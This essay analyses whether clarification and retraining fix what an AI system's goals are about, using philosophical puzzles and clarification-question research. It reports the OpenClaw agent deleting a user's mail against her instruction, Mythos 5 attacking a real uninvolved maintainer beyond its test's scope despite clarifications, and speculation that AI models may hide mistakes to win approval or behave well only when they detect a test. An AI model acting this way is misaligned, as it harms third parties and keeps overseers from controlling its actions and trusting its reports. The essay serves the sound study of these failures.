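# Whether clarification and continued interaction after deployment narrow an AI system's goal content

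## Goal content and why behavior leaves it open

The goal content of an AI system is what its goals are about, meaning the condition in the world that would satisfy them. The content of a chess program's goal is winning the game, and the content of a thermostat's goal is a room at a certain temperature. Goal content is harder to state for systems that learn from large amounts of data, because developers do not write the goals in directly. They train the system until it behaves well, and good behavior usually fits several accounts of what its goals are. After deployment, people answer the system's questions, correct it and rate its work, and some of this feedback is used in further training. These exchanges may narrow the range of accounts that fit. Whether they do depends on what it takes for a goal to be about one thing, and on why behavior left the range open to begin with.

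### What a goal is about

Philosophers usually treat beliefs and desires as attitudes toward propositions. A person can believe that it is raining or want it to rain, and both attitudes are toward the same proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, extends this scheme to machines. On his account, a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. This description doesn't require deciding whether thermostats or AI systems have minds. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

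The proposition in a goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy the goal and those that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone whose desire to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 is satisfied by smoking one but not by smoking a Café Crème. Goal content is hard to infer from a record of past behavior because the division also covers outcomes that nobody has encountered yet.

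The words people use to state a want also don't reliably specify everything that would or wouldn't satisfy it. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who truthfully says she wants to drink milk but doesn't drink the spoiled milk in the refrigerator, although she believes it is the only milk available. They argue that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Millie is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, so her desire cannot be one that just any milk would satisfy. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends against such cases the standard view that a desire for something is satisfied if that thing comes about. The dispute is about how a sentence about a want relates to the want itself, and neither side has to think that a friend who knew only Millie's sentence could pour her a drink she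 would like.

### The inbox example

Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "keep my inbox clear." The user may want no message that needs a reply to be overlooked, or may want to see an empty list. On an ordinary day, both goals lead the assistant to archive the receipts and newsletters, draft answers to everything else, and file those messages too. Then a landlord writes about renewing a lease, and only the user, who is on a long flight, can decide. The assistant should leave the letter at the top of the list if the user wants nothing overlooked, but file it away if the user wants an empty list. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* jokes about an extreme version of the second goal, in which an AI reaches "Inbox Zero" very easily by deleting all the mail.

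Besides the doubt about the person, there is a separate doubt about the machine, which requires distinguishing task goals from standing goals. A task goal is what the system is trying to achieve in its current job, here keeping this inbox clear, and instructions in its context largely set it. A standing goal is an aim that the system acquired in training and brings to every job. Developers try to instill a good one. A model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a project on aligning models through a written document, asks the model to be "genuinely helpful" and to understand what a person actually needs. If such training succeeds, the assistant's standing goal is to do what the user wants, and it takes on the inbox because the user asked.

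Chalmers makes a related distinction between attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, and dispositional attitudes, which it would encode in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A standing goal would be encoded in the weights, while a task goal depends on the text of the conversation and the activations that text produces.

Training may have produced something other than the intended standing goal. One possibility, the approval rival, is that the system aims at the user's approval rather than at what the user wants. This hypothesis deserves attention because developers often train systems on people's ratings, which measure approval directly but benefit only indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive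 to the people judging them but no more often correct. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of flattering assistants, measures users' opinions of an assistant separately from the quality of the writing they produce with it, partly because preference signals can reward agreement. Neither work shows that any system has approval as its goal, since a habit of persuasive phrasing could produce the same results.

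In the inbox example, doing what the user wants and winning the user's approval can require different actions when the user doesn't check the work. Suppose the assistant misfiled an important letter two weeks ago, and the user, who glances at the list each evening and likes to see it short, hasn't noticed. An assistant that aims to do what the user wants has a reason to report the mistake, while one that aims at approval has a reason to keep quiet. On days without such a mistake, they may do identical work. Both may well ask what "clear" means, since knowing the user's wishes helps with either goal. An observer could therefore learn exactly how the user wants the inbox and still not know which goal the assistant has.

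### Why a record of behavior fits several contents

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that finds its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its path fits the goals of eating that particular piece, eating any cheese, and staving off hunger. An experimenter could swap in another piece, but finer questions would remain, such as whether the mouse wants the cheese now or only wants to secure it for later. More generally, they ask how an observer could distinguish a goal defined by a list of conditions from one defined by the same list plus one more. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse example doesn't support a claim that strong, but it does show that a run of successes fits every goal those successes would have satisfied.

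Two different goals can produce the same behavior until the environment changes. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Every training run had fitted "get the coin" and "go to that spot" equally well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the point to AI systems trained by reward. A system that seeks reward for its own sake and one that complies in order to gain long-term power would both do whatever training selects for, but could then act very differently in deployment.

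Inferring a goal from an action also requires some idea of what the agent believes, and inferring a belief requires some idea of its goal. With animals, observers can make safe guesses about drives such as feeding and fleeing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that observers of language models are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. If the assistant archives the landlord's letter, it may be aiming for an empty list, or it may be aiming to have nothing overlooked and wrongly believe that the user has already replied. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats a more favorable case, in which the observer has data on both the system's decisions and the reward values. Even then, behavior only partly determines what the system will do in a new environment, because different internal models of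 the world could produce the same decisions. The observer can derive bounds on the system's beliefs, but generally not a single prediction.

### The quus example

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a more radical version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A skeptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

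x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done has the same answer under addition and quus, so past use cannot show which one they meant. Kripke grants that the suggestion that they meant quus is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the skeptic asks what that fact is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses that this challenge is metaphysical. The skeptic allows that the person remembers everything and calculates perfectly, and lets them cite any fact about their conduct or mind.

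The person might reply that they learned a general rule, which covers large numbers as well as small ones. The skeptic can reinterpret the rule just as easily as the word "plus". The person might instead appeal to their dispositions, since they were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Some numbers are too long for any human to take in within a lifetime, and the skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri although nobody could ever get it there intact, and that a disposition to add might likewise extend past a person's practical limits. Paul Boghossian thought the comparison fails because the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain an ordinary glass, whereas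 the person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to take in such long numbers.

Errors are a further difficulty for the view that people's dispositions determine what they mean. Someone who regularly forgets to carry, and so gives 28 for 19 + 19, seems to be adding badly. On this view, though, that person is correctly computing some other function. Kripke's own solution appeals to a community's practice of agreement and correction, and philosophers still dispute whether it works.

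The puzzle carries over to goals because a goal, like a rule, has to apply to cases that have not come up. Call an inbox "quclear" if it has never reached 200,000 messages and no message needing a reply is overlooked, or if it has reached that number and is now empty. The record of an assistant that has managed only small mailboxes fits "clear" and "quclear" equally well. "Quclear" is a silly guess about a real assistant's goal, but the approval rival is harder to dismiss because it is no more contrived than the intended goal and training could plausibly lead to it.

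Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the quus argument to language models, with a model's finite training data in place of a person's finite history of sums. They found that models that add almost perfectly at the lengths they met in training collapse on longer numbers. They take this as a sign that the models never learned the rule, since a system that had learned it should get worse only gradually. This is reasonable evidence about the models' competence but weaker evidence about what they were computing, because the same answers could come from failed addition or from correctly computing a different function.

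### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several hypotheses, one of which may be true. If there is indeterminacy, no fact settles which hypothesis is true, so more evidence can't settle it either. The agent's target was at least underdetermined before the researchers moved the coin, which ruled out one candidate. Kripke's skeptic grants all the evidence there could be and still alleges indeterminacy.

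W. V. Quine, who made indeterminacy a central topic in the philosophy of language, thought that beliefs could be indeterminate too. He held that most attributions of belief are true or false because of some physical state of the believer. But in a few cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought that nothing in a person's nerves, and so nothing in what they do or would do, separates belief from lip service. His example was belief in the essential nobility of man. Smith and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which someone arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home. There may be no deeper truth about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface or other. Smith and colleagues add that this does not make all beliefs indefinite. Likewise, it could be definite that the assistant's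 goal concerns email, but indefinite whether it concerns neglected messages or the length of the list.

Either condition can apply to the user or the assistant. The user may have a settled wish about letters like the landlord's that the assistant has not learned, or may never have formed one. Training may have given the assistant a definite standing goal that nobody has yet identified. Or it may have left nothing in the assistant that settles whether its goal is to do what the user wants or to get the user's approval, perhaps because the two always coincided in training. A well-chosen exchange can reveal a fact that already existed. If there was no such fact, the exchange could narrow the range of possible contents only by helping to create one.

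### What happens after deployment

Exchanges with a deployed system leave traces in different places. Many stay in the context window, the text a language model processes to produce its next output. Some systems also save notes to files and load them in later sessions. A developer may also train on collected conversations or ratings, which changes the weights.

A mishap from February 2026 shows how much it can matter where an instruction is kept. Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to look through her mail and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long history to fit the context window. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison,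 Yue explained that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It kept deleting mail while she typed at it to stop. Yue had also edited the agent's stored notes beforehand. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes an exchange in which she told a commenter that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find.

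Her instruction shaped the agent's task only as long as the software kept it in the model's input. Losing it changed the agent's behavior but not the underlying model's weights, so the accident is not evidence that any standing goal changed. A stored note lasts longer and can look like a standing goal, since a line such as "be proactive" applies to job after job, but anyone can remove it by deleting the file. Retraining changes the weights, where a standing goal would reside. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that the motivations of AI systems will evolve during deployment, particularly if the systems gain better memory and can keep learning. If a developer retrained the email assistant every month on its users' ratings, and users gave high marks for a short list and a cheerful report, its standing goal could drift toward approval even if it was initially the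 intended one.

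## Changing behavior, changing beliefs and fixing what a goal is about

When the user's flight lands, the landlord's letter is in a folder and the list is empty. The user writes to the email assistant, "Leave anything that only I can decide at the top." The next morning an insurer writes to ask which of two policies to renew, and the assistant leaves the insurer's letter at the top. The correction has changed the assistant's behavior, perhaps by giving it information about the user, by giving it a new goal, or by making its old goal definite enough to cover such letters.

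### Four effects of a correction

An exchange changes a system's behavior if the system then does something it would not otherwise have done. This can happen without any change of goal. For example, a courier on the way to 41 Mill Road learns that the parcel is for number 14 and turns around. The courier's belief about the address has changed, but the goal is still to get the parcel to the person who ordered it.

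Evidential narrowing occurs when an exchange provides evidence that rules out some hypotheses about content that was already fixed. In the inbox example, the correction gives the assistant evidence about what the user wants, and the assistant's response gives an observer evidence about what the assistant wants. Only the response is evidence about the assistant's own goal content. An exchange can narrow the hypotheses without changing any behavior. If the assistant mentions, unprompted, that it misfiled a letter two weeks ago, the user gains some evidence against the approval rival, even though the assistant would have acted the same way anyway.

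In constitutive narrowing, the exchange helps give the goal one content where several fitted before. *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who applies the concept of a sofa competently in many cases but has no view on whether it covers broad, overstuffed armchairs. Without a community to settle the matter, there may be no fact about whether it does. Some philosophers reply that the concept is merely vague, which would still leave something to settle. If the person later joined other speakers and they all agreed to exclude armchairs, it would be natural to say that the agreement made the concept more definite, rather than that it revealed what the concept already covered. An assistant whose training never distinguished an empty list from a list with nothing overlooked might be in a similar position before the user's correction.

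Replacement gives the system a different goal without settling what the old one was about. If the user had written, "My sister is handling the letters now, so just keep the list empty," the assistant would have a new task goal, but nobody would know any better what it had been trying to do the week before.

The same message can affect a task goal and a standing goal differently. The user's correction gives the task of keeping the inbox clear a more definite condition, or perhaps a new one. But if the assistant's standing goal is to do what the user wants, the correction is only information about how to do that, like the courier's new address. An assistant that aims at approval would also leave the insurer's letter at the top, so doing that is no evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant aims at approval.

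### Tests and their limits

Deleting the exchange from the context and presenting the same letter again tests whether a change in behavior depends on the conversation. If the assistant files the letter, the change depended on having that text in the context, as it did when Yue's OpenClaw agent lost her instruction during compaction. If the assistant still leaves the letter at the top, the change was stored somewhere else, such as in a saved note or the model's weights.

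Neither result shows whether the exchange changed the system's beliefs or its goals. A courier who loses the slip with the corrected address goes back to number 41 with the same goal as before, and one who memorizes the address may remember it for life without gaining a new goal. Even if the behavior reverses, the exchange may have fixed what the goal was about for as long as the exchange was in the context, because a task goal can be definite and last only an afternoon.

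Cases are useful for evidential narrowing when nobody has mentioned them and the candidate goals recommend different actions. Since the user's complaint was about a landlord, a tester could send the assistant a school consent form that needs a parent's decision. If the assistant files the form, it probably has not adopted the goal of leaving the user's decisions to the user. If it leaves the form at the top, the tester can discard the hypothesis that it learned only a rule about landlords and insurers.

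The test covers only the cases the tester thinks of, and contents like "quclear" can differ from the intended one in other cases. An assistant with the right goal might also fail through poor judgment, because it doesn't realize that the form needs a decision. Passing doesn't show whether the assistant understood its old goal better or acquired a new one, since a new goal would also cover unmentioned cases.

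To tell whether a correction narrowed an assistant's goal or replaced it, we have to look at what the assistant did before the correction. Suppose that on the Tuesday before, it filed a letter from the bank that only the user could answer. The test is whether the filing now counts as either correct or mistaken under the goal the assistant had on Tuesday. If the narrowing was only evidential, the filing was already one or the other on Tuesday, though nobody could tell which. If the narrowing was constitutive, the filing was neither on Tuesday but may be one or the other now. If the correction replaced the goal, it set a standard for later letters but didn't settle whether filing the bank's letter was correct under the old goal.

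The idea that a later exchange could settle what an earlier goal required has a counterpart in the philosophy of language. In *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use*, Jackman observes that people credit past utterances with more definite contents than the use of the words up to that time could have settled. If they are right, either later use helps determine what the words meant earlier, or use does not determine meaning at all. Jackman prefers the first option. Critics object that it conflicts with ordinary linguistic practice. Jackman replies in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* that they confuse how people ascribe contents with people's general beliefs about meaning.

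Jackman also restricts the view to changes of use with epistemic motives, such as getting a classification right, and excludes changes with pragmatic motives. A similar restriction would help with the inbox example. "You missed the point of what I asked" might settle what Tuesday's goal required, but "my sister is handling the letters now" could not. This is only an analogy, since Jackman is writing about what speakers mean, not about corrections to machines.

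The past-conduct test is hard to run in practice. The tester might watch whether the assistant goes back to retrieve the bank's letter, but an assistant with a new goal of keeping the user's decisions visible would retrieve it too. The tester might also ask the assistant whether the filing was a mistake, but its reply is also behavior, and training on people's ratings could favor an apology whatever the goal had been.

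A copy of the assistant saved before the correction would provide better evidence. If the copy consistently leaves such letters at the top when it understands them, the content was probably fixed already, and Tuesday's filing was a slip. If its choice changes with irrelevant details, such as the order in which the mail arrived, that is some evidence that the content was not yet fixed. Neither result is conclusive, because the copy's dispositions may include errors, like those of the person who forgets to carry.

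### Slow switching

The courier acts differently with the same goal. Philosophers have also described the opposite case, in which the content of a person's thoughts changes while their behavior stays the same. This case builds on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a remote planet that looks exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Oscar lives on Earth, his double lives on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. Many philosophers have the intuition that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his double's refers to XYZ, even though the two are internally alike.

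They conclude that what someone thinks depends partly on the environment, a view called externalism. Other speakers are part of that environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American and British English swap the meanings of "chicory" and "endive". An American and a Briton who can't tell the two greens apart could be alike in every relevant internal respect and still mean different plants by "chicory".

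In 1988 Tyler Burge discussed what would happen to someone who moved between Earth and Twin Earth without knowing it, and *Content and Self-Knowledge* (Boghossian 1989) developed the case. Suppose someone takes Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. He notices no change and keeps asking for "water". At first his word still refers to the liquid on Earth. But he now uses it around XYZ and with people who mean XYZ by it, and externalists generally think that he will eventually mean XYZ too.

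If so, the content of his desires changes too. When Oscar orders a glass of water on his first evening, he wants H2O, so the XYZ the waiter brings does not satisfy his desire. Years later he places the same order, the waiter brings the same liquid, and he gets what he wants. His words and movements are the same both times. Deleting an exchange from his memory would not reveal the change, because no particular exchange caused it. He also treats unfamiliar samples of the liquid as he always would have.

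Philosophers disagree about how the switch ends. According to Boghossian, Oscar may replace his old concept with the new one or keep both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* adds that his concept might come to cover either liquid, or that there might be no fact about which concept his word expresses. Every outcome except replacement would leave Oscar with wider or less definite content than he started with, so continued interaction doesn't always narrow what someone's thoughts are about.

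The transition is also untidy because, as Jane Heal notes, Oscar might explain what he means by "water" in his first days on Twin Earth by mentioning both last week's bath and the glass in front of him. She asks what would make a switch complete, and answers that, on Putnam's theory, samples from the new planet gradually replace earlier ones as the standard for what else counts as water.

Sanford Goldberg suggests reading Oscar's words in terms of his present surroundings by default, but allows exceptions. For instance, when Oscar means to report a particular event that happened on Earth, the older meaning may apply if he would reject the Twin Earth reading once told about the switch. This resembles the past-conduct test, except that the person giving the verdict first learns all the relevant facts.

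Boghossian argued that if what a person thinks depends partly on their relations to the environment, it is hard to see how they could know what they think just by looking inward. After a switch, Oscar would deny that he had recently thought with a different but similar concept, and he would be wrong. Burge held that people still have a secure kind of knowledge of their present thoughts. Someone who judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" cannot be mistaken, because making the judgment involves having the thought.

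Burge's point does not help Oscar detect the switch, because the judgment is true on both planets. An observer who relies on an AI system's reports could face the same difficulty. An assistant could truly report that it is trying to keep the inbox "clear" both before and after a change in what would satisfy that goal, and it could sincerely deny that anything had changed.

How much Oscar's case shows depends on whether externalism is true, and John Searle, Noam Chomsky and others have rejected the arguments for it. Some philosophers, including Chalmers, accept that one kind of content depends on the environment but hold that another, narrow content, does not. On one version of this view, narrow content is a function from environments to ordinary contents. The function yields H2O for Earth and XYZ for Twin Earth, and Oscar has the same function in his head throughout.

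A less contested example is an assistant whose standing goal drifts toward approval during retraining, with no visible change in its behavior on ordinary days. There would still be some letter that it would handle differently than before. Oscar's case is more extreme because, if externalists are right, the content of his desire has changed even though he would respond to every glass of liquid exactly as before.

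### The Mythos 5 replay

A recent experiment produced a different mismatch, in which new information changed what an AI system said but not what it did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

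During the attack the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, telling the model the truth should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work produced by compaction, removing wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and others that the attack was outside the authorized scope or would affect real people. In some runs the model resumed its task from the edited summary, and in others the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer.

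With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared further steps. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The researchers told the model this by editing its own notes, which still listed the attack among the possible next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that instructions about scope would often arrive in a prompt instead. No user or developer interrupted the model to correct it, so the result doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have ignored a person who did.

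One explanation is that Mythos 5 did not believe the maintainer was real. When the researchers asked whether he or she was, it often answered no and gave reasons that did not support the answer. For example, it noted that the maintainer's project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

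They also questioned the model after each turn of the runs with 16 clarifications. The longer the attack continued, the more often the model said the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed during those runs and judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 cases and supported a link in one. The trend helps explain the gap between what the model said and what it did, since its answer before resuming work may not match what it assumes later.

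The maintainer in the replay was simulated, and a model that recognized this would have been right to disbelieve its notes. But Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of these runs whether its tool results were simulated, so such suspicion probably explains little of the effect.

Another explanation is that Mythos 5 had a different goal from the intended one. It may have aimed to complete the task and given little weight to harming a stranger. In many of the runs in which it attacked, there was no mention of possible real-world harm in its reasoning. The researchers built 100 other simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to carry through an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs. When it stopped short, the reasons it gave in its reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, whereas those given by several other models were mostly harm or the limits of the task.

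Both explanations can be partly right. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's poor arguments as "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive is to complete assigned tasks. If they are right, the goal partly causes the disbelief, and giving the model more facts would do little to correct it. They say their evidence about the role of training is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

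The effect of the explicit prohibition does not show whether the system had a different goal or did not believe the situation was real. A system that believes the maintainer is a character in an exercise can still obey a rule against attacking that character, and a system that cares only about completing its assignment can treat the rule as part of the assignment.

Mythos 5 may also have no single goal behind both its answers and its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Training might then have produced one set of dispositions for discussing harm and another for pursuing a task. Nothing would settle which set reflects Mythos 5's goal, just as nothing settles what Oscar means by "water" in his first week on Twin Earth. But uneven generalization is compatible with a single, definite goal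 that the system applies badly during long tasks.

Comparisons with other models give another reason to be cautious about treating answers as evidence. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5 and two of Anthropic's Opus models) still showed a clear gap between answers and conduct. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

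In the replay, models that stopped attacking typically left in place what they had already done to the maintainer. This is weak evidence that they had not come to see those steps as mistakes by the standard of their own goal, since a system that had would have had a reason to undo them. But such a system might still have left them in place because it overlooked them or avoided any further contact with the maintainer's project.

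Later models behaved much better in the 100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 tried to carry through an attack in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. They were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. A model that recognized the test could behave well even if its goals had not improved.

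## What a clarifying question settles

The email assistant could have prevented the trouble over the landlord's letter by asking the user before the flight, "If a letter needs a decision that only you can make, should I leave it at the top of the list or file it?" The answer would have been evidence about what the user wanted. The strength of that evidence would have depended on what the assistant already believed and on how reliably the user answers such questions.

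### Updating on an answer

The standard model of a clarifying question starts with a list of candidate intentions, a prior, and a set of answer probabilities. The prior is the probability the assistant gives each candidate before it asks. The answer probabilities are how likely each reply would be if a given candidate were the true one. When a reply arrives, the assistant applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's prior probability by the probability of that reply given that candidate, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

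Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the user wants nothing overlooked and that the user wants an empty list. Suppose also that the user's answer matches what they really want 90% of the time, since people sometimes misread a question or reply in a hurry. The user writes back, "Leave it at the top." A user who wants nothing overlooked is nine times as likely to say this as one who wants an empty list, so the odds move from even to 9 to 1:

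posterior odds = prior odds × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1 × 9 = 9

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, using a quantity called entropy. For two candidates with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Even odds have an entropy of 1 bit, and odds of 9 to 1 have an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The answer has therefore removed about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. "File it" would have removed the same amount by moving the odds equally far the other way. So 0.53 bits is also the question's expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy over the answers the assistant might receive. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, give the general definition:

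expected information gain = average over answers of [H(goal | conversation) − H(goal | conversation, question, answer)]

An answer would yield the full bit if it were always right and nothing if it were unrelated to the user's wishes. Asking the same question again would add only about 0.21 bits, even if the user's errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because someone who misreads a question once is likely to misread it again.

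These figures apply only to the candidates on the list. The user might want letters like the landlord's forwarded to a sister, but if the assistant gives that possibility zero probability, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the user replies. Because people's intentions are too varied to list in full, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a short list, score how well each candidate fits the conversation, and revise the list as the conversation goes on. However good the list is, the answer can't distinguish some candidates. A user who wants a clear inbox and one who wants a "quclear" inbox would say the same thing about the landlord's letter, so the answer leaves the odds between those two unchanged.

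### When a question is worth its cost

Questions also take up the user's time. Suppose a wrong guess about the letter wastes 20 minutes of the user's time, whichever way the assistant errs, and answering a question takes one minute. If the assistant is equally likely to guess right or wrong, acting without asking wastes 10 minutes on average. One answer lowers the chance of a wrong guess to 10%, so the assistant should ask, because the user would then lose only three minutes on average, including the minute spent answering.

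Once the odds are 9 to 1, asking again has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits, but it wouldn't help the assistant choose better. If the new answer agreed with the old one, the odds would rise to 81 to 1 and the assistant would leave the letter at the top, as it already planned to. If the new answer disagreed, the odds would fall back to even, and the assistant would still have no reason to prefer a different plan.

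Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, illustrate the same difference with an agent choosing between two flights on one airline. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would reveal a preference but wouldn't help the agent choose a flight. Asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice. To measure a question's value, they run the same agent several times from the same point, with and without the question, and compare the results, so an agent that would have done equally well without asking gets no credit for the question.

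Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give an assistant a numerical penalty for each question it asks and each word of its answer. The assistant does best to ask when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty. Otherwise it can guess, or answer several readings of the request at once, which is awkward in a spoken conversation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, likewise weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort it demands of the user.

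An assistant may also be unsure of something that the user can't help with. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has agents report doubts about the request separately from doubts about their next action. "Find me a shirt" leaves out the color and size, so the agent should ask. If the request is complete but the shop sells many similar shirts, the agent should search carefully. Similarly, an email assistant that can't tell whether the landlord's letter calls for a decision should reread the letter before it asks what "clear" means.

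Acting first and accepting a correction can sometimes replace a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat clarification as an assistance game, in which the human and the machine share a reward function that only the human knows. Their assistant compares the expected result of asking with that of acting and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer with little effort, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. In household planning tasks where users couldn't correct it, it satisfied 56 to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In the case of the landlord's letter, a correction might come too late because the user is on a plane.

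### Experiments with withheld details

In most experiments on clarifying questions, researchers take a complete task, hide part of the description from the assistant, and give the hidden part to a simulated user, usually another language model. They then measure how well the assistant does on the original task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) states the aim as measuring how much of the omitted intent an assistant can learn to recover through interaction.

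Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested this with software repairs. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports of real problems in open-source programs to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages. Before the coding agent began work, a separate model asked questions, and GPT-5 answered them from the original report. On 250 incomplete reports, the agent solved 22.4% of the problems without any questions, compared with 41.6% when it had the complete reports. Questions from CLARITI, a small model they trained to ask them, raised this to 36.8%, which closed three quarters of the gap. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, it averaged 5.1, and the agent solved 35.6% of the problems.

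The user had to be able to answer the questions. A typical person reporting a bug can paste an error message but can't describe the internal state of a cache manager. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues stopped rewarding CLARITI for answerable questions during training, its success rate fell to 24.4%, little better than not asking.

Of the kinds of missing information the study examined, error information had the strongest association with success. Descriptions of the expected behavior, the category closest to a statement of the user's goal, had a weaker one. This ranking is only suggestive because the confidence intervals overlapped. Still, an error message helps the agent fix the program but gives it little information about what would count as fixed. Part of the rise in success therefore came from better information about the problem rather than a narrower task goal.

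In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), the missing detail is closer to the content of the request. In one example, a model that can see a table with figures for 2018 and 2019 is asked, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" An untrained model asked for more context, the simulated user restated the query, and the model gave a wrong total. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

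CIGAsk trains a model with two rewards. The first favors questions that elicit useful replies, by comparing the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The second rewards asking when a query is ambiguous and penalizes asking when it isn't or failing to ask when it is. On a test of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.312 for the same model answering directly without the extra training. When trained without the reward for useful replies, the model still asked on 76% of ambiguous queries, but its score on the queries where it asked fell from 0.768 to 0.700. It asked on only 17% of ambiguous queries when trained without the reward for asking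 at the right time.

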